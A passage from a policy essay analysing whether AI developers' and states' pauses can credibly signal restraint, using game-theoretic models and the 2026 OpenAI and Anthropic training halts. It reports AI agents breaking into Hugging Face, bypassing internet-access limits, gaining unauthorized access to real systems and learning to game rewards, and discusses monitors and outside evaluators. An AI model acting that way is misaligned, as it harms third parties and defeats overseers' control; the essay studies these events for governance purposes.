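The warning is sound, but it doesn't show how often rivals have restrained themselves when they had a lot to gain. Governments dropped many of these projects because they were expensive, impractical or inferior to something else, and few had promised anyone they would stop. The lists also omit secret programs that continued. The cases are good evidence that states don't build everything they can, but weaker evidence on whether a rival should trust a particular pause.

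Artificial intelligence also lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned technologies had a single institutional owner or needed many years of spending before they were useful, whereas AI has many developers and earns money at each stage of development.

### If the prize is overwhelming

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines a case in which the United States continues developing AI until it outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, and has to reassure rivals about how it will use the resulting power. Rivals may believe that AI will give someone a decisive advantage, though Patell and Guest doubt that it necessarily will. They set aside the option of not building the technology, but their argument still applies to a partial pause, because a state whose capability grows while it pauses will eventually have to convince others of how it will use that capability.

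Patell and Guest first identify the power shift problem. A signal has to indicate how the state will behave once it is much stronger, when the old constraints may no longer matter. A penalty of many billions of dollars is large today but might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The type shift problem is the danger, familiar from Germany in 1916, that the state's intentions will change. Patell and Guest add that the prospect of dominance may change the aims even of leaders already in office. No official has ever held this kind of power, so a rival has no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

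Together, the two problems undermine most ordinary costly signals. As the earlier example of sunk costs showed, an aggressive state will accept almost any loss now for a large enough gain later. Once it is dominant, it may also have little to fear from voters or foreign governments.

The paper finds one condition under which tied hands would separate the two types of state. An aggressive state must fear leaving its advantage unused more than it fears an early war, perhaps because its rival would then catch up. In the earlier example, war was a loss of 10 and exploiting the advantage was a gain of 30. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 40, and the aggressive state would have to count the danger of waiting as a loss of at least 10. It would then refuse to make the promise, so making it would prove restraint. But such a state would be choosing a war now over a risk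 later, and few governments are likely to do that.

If a third party returns a state's deposited assets on a fixed date, the state can wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest suggest housing AI chips abroad indefinitely. The United States could use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest also mention depositing historical artifacts, which AI would not make more plentiful.

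### Removing the option

A stronger approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, in which the state acts now to make the feared action difficult or impossible later. The state could build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that have them but refuse to use them against other countries, no matter who gives the order. A related proposal is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or that disable themselves when they cross a border.

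If such a guarantee worked and rivals could confirm it, changes of government would matter much less. The obstacles are large:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
- A rival would have to confirm both that the known systems are safe and that no hidden ones exist.
- A system that is harmless in itself might help to invent a weapon that isn't.
- A restricted system might help to build an unrestricted successor.

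Most research pauses do little to prevent the work from resuming. Berg's colleagues and the influenza researchers kept their skills, and the influenza groups later resumed the same line of work. A government that wanted its pause to count as a guarantee would have to give up something it needed to resume, and if what it needs is knowledge, it may have nothing suitable to give up.

### Why a rival's doubts can help

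Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they drop the assumption that the rival is certain of the danger. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Reassurance then only has to lower the rival's fear enough to make an attack look like a bad choice.

A made-up example illustrates how much this can matter. As before, suppose the rival would lose 10 by fighting now and 50 by being exploited later, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20%. Suppose it also thinks that an America with a decisive advantage would have a 40% chance of abusing it. If the rival is certain that America will get the advantage, it attacks. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that America would then get it, the overall chance of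 exploitation is only 12% and it waits. If both chances are 80%, the overall chance is about 26%. To prevent an attack, America would then have to lower the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse from 40% to about 31%, which is much easier than proving its good intentions.

The rival may also expect to catch up after a few years, in which case the promise has to last only that long.

This is probably the most useful part of the paper for anyone judging a partial pause, since real governments are uncertain about all three questions. But those doubts may fade if the technology works, because each advance will make a decisive advantage look more plausible. Reassurance will then become harder as it becomes more important. Secrecy could have the same effect, because a rival that can't see how far the work has gone may think it is nearly finished.

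### A race that neither side wants

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, would be easier to restrain than its supporters think. Those supporters assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but argue that, if it is true, rivals have reason to attack before the project succeeds, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and whoever did control it could overthrow the government at home.

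Two informed states would therefore both prefer that nobody build it. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each state wants to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Verification could then be far from perfect and still be enough, because neither side is looking for a chance to cheat.

In the paper's numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone. Those two figures have probably been swapped, because they would make holding back the better choice whatever the other state does, which contradicts the paper's text. With the figures corrected, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that the other will too.

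That low threshold depends on treating a state that holds back alone as only slightly worse off than one in a race. Supporters of racing think a state that holds back alone would be at its rival's mercy. If being left behind is worth −50 instead of 0, the state needs to be about 86% confident. If racing is also worth −40, because of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, the required confidence falls to about 56%.

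In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, with results just as bad. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. Adding the dangers of war and of dictatorship at home would lower the required confidence, but by how much is a matter of judgment. Although a trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, two frightened states could still need very good evidence of each other's restraint.

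### Can outsiders tell the work apart?

For that evidence, Katzke and Futerman rely on outsiders being able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. They borrow a test from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who hold that arms control works best when military and civilian versions of a technology look different and the technology is not widely integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that AI in general meets neither condition. They think superintelligence would meet both, because a project would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see, and because nothing in the economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet.

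The premise is fairly strong for construction, since a state could hardly hide an enormous building and its power supply. But a satellite image cannot show whether the computers inside are training a commercial model or something more dangerous, and companies use their largest data centers for products they sell. Patell and Guest point out that dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress. If so, there may be no separate project to find until late in the work.

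Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their case would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less computing power. Their case is also in some tension with their premise that superintelligence would be decisive only if its abilities grew extremely fast, possibly because AI was improving itself. Growth that fast might happen within months inside buildings that inspectors had already counted.

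A rival could probably check a limit on the size of data centers from outside, and perhaps a limit on the largest training runs with some cooperation. Checking a promise not to pursue superintelligence would be much harder, since researchers can work on better methods with ordinary equipment. Those methods would also reduce the computing power needed for a later breach, so a size limit that was safe when the two sides agreed to it might not stay safe.

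## What can rivals read from the partial AI pauses of 2026?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI developers, each publicly paused part of its research for safety reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. Anthropic had then found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Outsiders learned about the pauses almost entirely from the two companies.

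### What the companies stopped

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some small experimental runs.

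OpenAI stopped more work in late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) quoted the company's plan to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running an existing model.) *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) added that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

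Anthropic's pauses were narrower. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a pause in outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and another in the training environments the company considered riskier. (An environment is a set of tasks, with the software a model uses to attempt them.) The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judges the second pause smaller than OpenAI's.

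| What stopped | For how long | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | Smaller runs, other research, products | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs | More evidence of alignment, with no measure given |
| OpenAI: tool-using work with its most capable models | From late September | Work without tools or with weaker models | Confidence in additional safeguards |
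| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests | Over by 31 August | The company's own tests, after a brief stop | New practices for outside testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | Other training | Manual review or a better monitor |

News organizations mostly relayed these announcements, as Axios did in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra. But no outside body is known to have checked that the paused work stopped.

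### Would an opportunist have paused too?

Neither company presented its pause as a signal to a rival. This section applies the models of wartime promises to the companies, using invented probabilities. An opportunist here is a company that slows down only while it loses little by doing so.

Even an opportunistic company had good reasons to pause in August. Its agents had attacked strangers, customers and regulators were watching, and a model that can break out of a test can also damage the company that built it. Suppose a sincere company would pause after such an incident 95% of the time and an opportunistic one 80% of the time. An observer who was 30% confident of the company's sincerity before the pause should be only about 34% confident after it.

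The losses from the pauses are hard to establish. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing, but that expense is separate from the losses caused by pausing. The two-week pause took up under 4% of a year, and OpenAI spent it repairing systems it would have had to repair anyway. The new monitoring may be the larger sacrifice, since OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. The extra computing is needed for as long as the monitoring continues, but a rival cannot confirm that OpenAI is using it.

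Shelving a nearly finished product looks more convincing. If 60% of sincere companies and only 20% of opportunists would do it, an observer's confidence that the company is sincere rises from 30% to 56%. However, a model that ignores its limits may be hard to sell and may expose the company to lawsuits. If half of all opportunists would have shelved it for those reasons, confidence rises from 30% to only 34%. An observer therefore needs to know how marketable GPT-6.1 Astra was, which OpenAI knows far better than anyone else.

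A hidden lapse would have looked like ordinary work. The data centers stayed busy with permitted training, so satellite measurements of their heat would probably have shown nothing unusual. The August pause covered models "intended for deployment", so a team could have done the same training on a model meant only for research without violating that wording. Anthropic likewise decided for itself which environments were risky.

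A lapse might be unintentional. Anthropic admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments, which stayed in training longer as a result. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Its leaders could therefore announce a pause in good faith and wrongly believe that everyone was observing it.

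Anthropic's conditions for resuming were clearer than OpenAI's, because someone inside Anthropic could confirm that a reviewer had examined a given environment. OpenAI's condition for its largest run let the company decide how much evidence was enough. When OpenAI restarted the run, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met its standard or lowered it.

Anthropic also disclosed some earlier stops. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A company gains no reputation from a pause it keeps quiet about, so these stops are somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the August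 halts. But Anthropic disclosed them while it was under criticism, and cleaner environments also produce better models.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It rolled back that promise in February 2026 by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

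Anthropic's old pledge is not publicly known to have forced a pause, so the years in which it stood are weak evidence that the company would have kept it. Anthropic removed the pledge as AI models were approaching the abilities it was written for, and a company that had planned to keep it only until it became restrictive would have removed it at the same time.

A sincere company could have made the same change, though. A lone pause may not make the world safer if less careful rivals carry on, and Anthropic defended the change on roughly those grounds. It also changed its policy openly, unlike Germany in January 1917.

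The more common the innocent explanation is, the less the withdrawal should lower confidence that the company is sincere. If 30% of sincere companies and 80% of opportunists would have withdrawn the pledge, the withdrawal lowers confidence from 30% to 14%, and the August pause raises it only to 16%. If 60% of sincere companies would have withdrawn it, the withdrawal lowers confidence only to 24%.

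The withdrawal also shows that a company can abandon a public promise with little penalty. By November Anthropic was preparing what might be the largest stock market debut ever. Rivals therefore have less reason to trust its later promises unless something besides public opinion enforces them.

Later promises have been conditional in a similar way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to notice when it has reached that point and then act on it. The complaint seems fair, because the promise specifies no threshold and no one outside the company who could declare that Anthropic had crossed it.

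The change of policy suggests that Anthropic might keep a pledge that its competitors were also keeping. A company that prefers a general slowdown but fears slowing down alone is in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and it would have reason to keep such a pledge. But an opportunistic company would claim the same preference, since offering to slow down once everyone else does commits it to nothing until they agree.

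### Pacing without pausing

By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for greater coordination on the speed of AI development. The signatures are useful evidence because employees know more than outsiders about how their company works, and many would lose money if it grew more slowly. But signing a call for a coordinated slowdown does not confirm that the signer's own employer has slowed down.

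In its statement of 31 August, Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the industry, which it says should be "legible and verifiable". The August pauses were examples of pacing within a company.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, took up the second kind. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

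- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his second essay, in November, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable and proposed legislation including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

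Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. The leader in a race may favor a speed limit because it fears an accident or because the limit would preserve its lead, and the proposal alone does not show which.

Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his suggestion that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A rival could then mistake a company's growing lead for a slowdown, because its products would stop improving while its private models got better.

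METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

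At least one of those runs was therefore under way during or soon after Anthropic's pause, and another ended around the time of Amodei's essay or in the weeks after it. Neither was a lapse, since Anthropic had paused only some environments and Amodei had said that training would continue. The models might have arrived sooner without the pause, but the dates suggest that it interrupted progress very little.

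Someone relying on public information would have missed most of this. METR found that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, adds that someone looking only at the released models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed. Inspectors in Iraq similarly learned from new disclosures in 1995 how much they had overlooked.

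Anthropic's promises may soon face a harder test. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the findings show that the company has already crossed its own policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised new safety steps and a report on where the company stands against that policy. If Anthropic agrees with Cotra, rivals should learn more from its response than from the August pause, because it would now lose much more by slowing down.

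### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. He compares them to the supervisors that some regulators station inside banks.

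Anthropic admitted the first team on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They may publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may say that Anthropic has removed something and whether METR agrees. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest tier need permission to publish.

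These terms are better than those of the separate arrangement for the study of acceleration, which let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could speed up other developers, and McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Readers have to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind its conclusion. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control, where the secrets were military rather than commercial.

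Even the better terms may not cover everything a rival wants to know. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing and training among the things the company cannot fully publish, and that information would be the best evidence of whether it had slowed down. By December thezvi thought the companies were doing good things but had not delivered the full employee-like access they had promised.

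The team's small size is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," a security executive, Jacob Krell, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners. How much this matters depends on how long a violation lasts. If the evaluators could closely examine a randomly chosen fifth of the company's work each month, they would have a 20% chance of catching a forbidden project that runs for one month, but a 74% chance of catching one that runs for six. Employees might also tip them off, since Anthropic is encouraging staff to share information with them.

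Evaluators like these could have established, for example, which environments had stopped during the August pauses and whether anyone had relabeled a training run to keep it going. They would be much less able to assure a competitor that Anthropic will not change its policy again next year.

### Do partial slowdowns help?

People who favor unilateral steps can point to September, when Anthropic announced a specific commitment and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within days to match it. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside evaluation. This is close to the sequence of announced steps that Osgood recommended. Companies that have stopped part of their work once have also learned how, and might be able to stop more quickly in an emergency.

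On this view, crude verification is enough to begin with. Two governments could check an interim deal with spies, satellites and visiting inspectors while they develop better instruments. An inspector in a data center could see whether it has the fast cabling that links thousands of chips for a large training run, without learning anything about the models. The deal could slow the largest projects within weeks of a decision, though either side could still invent more efficient methods.

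One argument against relying on unverified slowdowns is that the companies themselves chose what to pause, what to call risky, when to resume and what to disclose, and they had investors and regulators to impress. OpenAI could restart its largest run ten days after announcing the hold without breaking any stated condition. METR's finding about the August risk report shows that published statements can mislead even when nothing in them is made up. An unverified pause may do more harm than good if it leads a regulator or a rival to relax.

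Rivals can learn a little from these slowdowns, because the abandoned release is visible and the companies described their own failures in embarrassing detail. But critics who call the slowdowns worthless are nearly right about the August pauses, which should raise an observer's confidence by only four points even on the assumptions used above.

Others think verification would not solve the problem either. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, argues that a global pause would have to bind every government and every firm in the computer industry. The large powers would not trust one another enough to stop, and they would not want to expose their software and hardware to foreign inspectors. Even if inspectors detected cheating, nobody could force a country the size of China or the United States to comply. A pause that worked would also require systematic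 surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

The group draws on its experience of trying to promote a neutral international body that would determine who was behind cyberattacks. It found that the obstacle was rival states' refusal to commit, not uncertainty about what the body should do. The group also worries about secrecy and state power at home. A presidential order in June 2026 created a voluntary process in which companies can give the government confidential access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The group compares this process with the decades in which the United States treated encryption as a weapon and tried to keep strong versions from civilians.

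This argument is strongest against a complete and permanent ban. Only a few companies can train the largest models, so a narrower limit would not require watching every firm that uses a computer. But the point about enforcement applies to narrow limits too. If China or the United States broke one, the other's main remedy would be to break it as well.

### Counting chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that relies on overseeing AI hardware. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, along with research that could bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

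An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned total, so clusters too small to monitor would pose little danger under present methods. But 10,000 chips at the same speed would reach it in about three days. Inspectors who visited a large site once a month could easily miss such a run, so the coalition would need instruments that report continuously.

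With this system, a rival could see how many chips the other side has, where they are, and roughly whether they are training a model or serving customers. The rival would have learned little about the halts of August 2026, because chip monitoring does not show whether a training environment is risky or safe. Evaluators inside a company can judge that, but they may not find an undisclosed second data center. The ban on research would be the hardest part to verify.

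Daley considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, with less risk of surprise. He warns that even brief compliance reports, collected over months, could reveal a laboratory's schedule, and that each side would have to worry about what future AI systems might infer from stored data. He wants the inspected side to be able to confirm exactly what the monitoring instruments disclosed, but considers it unproven that this would work against a hostile state. Speed also matters, because a system that finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

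Daley's bargain also depends on what each side expects to win. A country that thinks a small lead will soon disappear has reason to exchange warnings, but one that expects its lead to become permanent would give up some of that advantage by doing so.

### What Beijing can see

A pause that reassures a competitor may mean little to a foreign government. OpenAI and Anthropic hire from the same talent pool, face the same American regulators, and can copy each other's commitments within days. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If OpenAI breaks a promise to outside evaluators, Anthropic has a fair chance of hearing about it.

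China's government has to judge the American government as well as American companies. OpenAI's halts did not commit Washington to anything, and Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". An American company can also resume work because its government wants it to, or because a competitor never stopped. METR is an independent check for American readers, but Beijing may see it as one more American organization, and no counterpart has the kind of access to Chinese laboratories that would reassure Washington.

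Amodei's plan has a further weakness as a signal to China. He wants to keep restrictions on selling it advanced chips, and he presents a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time without sacrificing the American lead. A country that slows down only as far as its lead allows gives up very little, so an opportunist in Kydd's model would do the same. These terms may still be sensible policy, and Washington would hardly accept others. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. It would probably have said something similar about a more generous plan, but this one made the charge easier to argue.

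The two governments have begun to talk. Axios (September 2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his second essay.

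Neither government announced a limit on AI development, so there is no restraint yet for the other to verify. The incident channel could still be useful. If American agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an attack. A prompt admission from Washington might prevent retaliation, as in contrite tit-for-tat. But a government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to call it an accident, so China would have reason to ask for logs and other evidence. American companies would have to decide how much to hand over.
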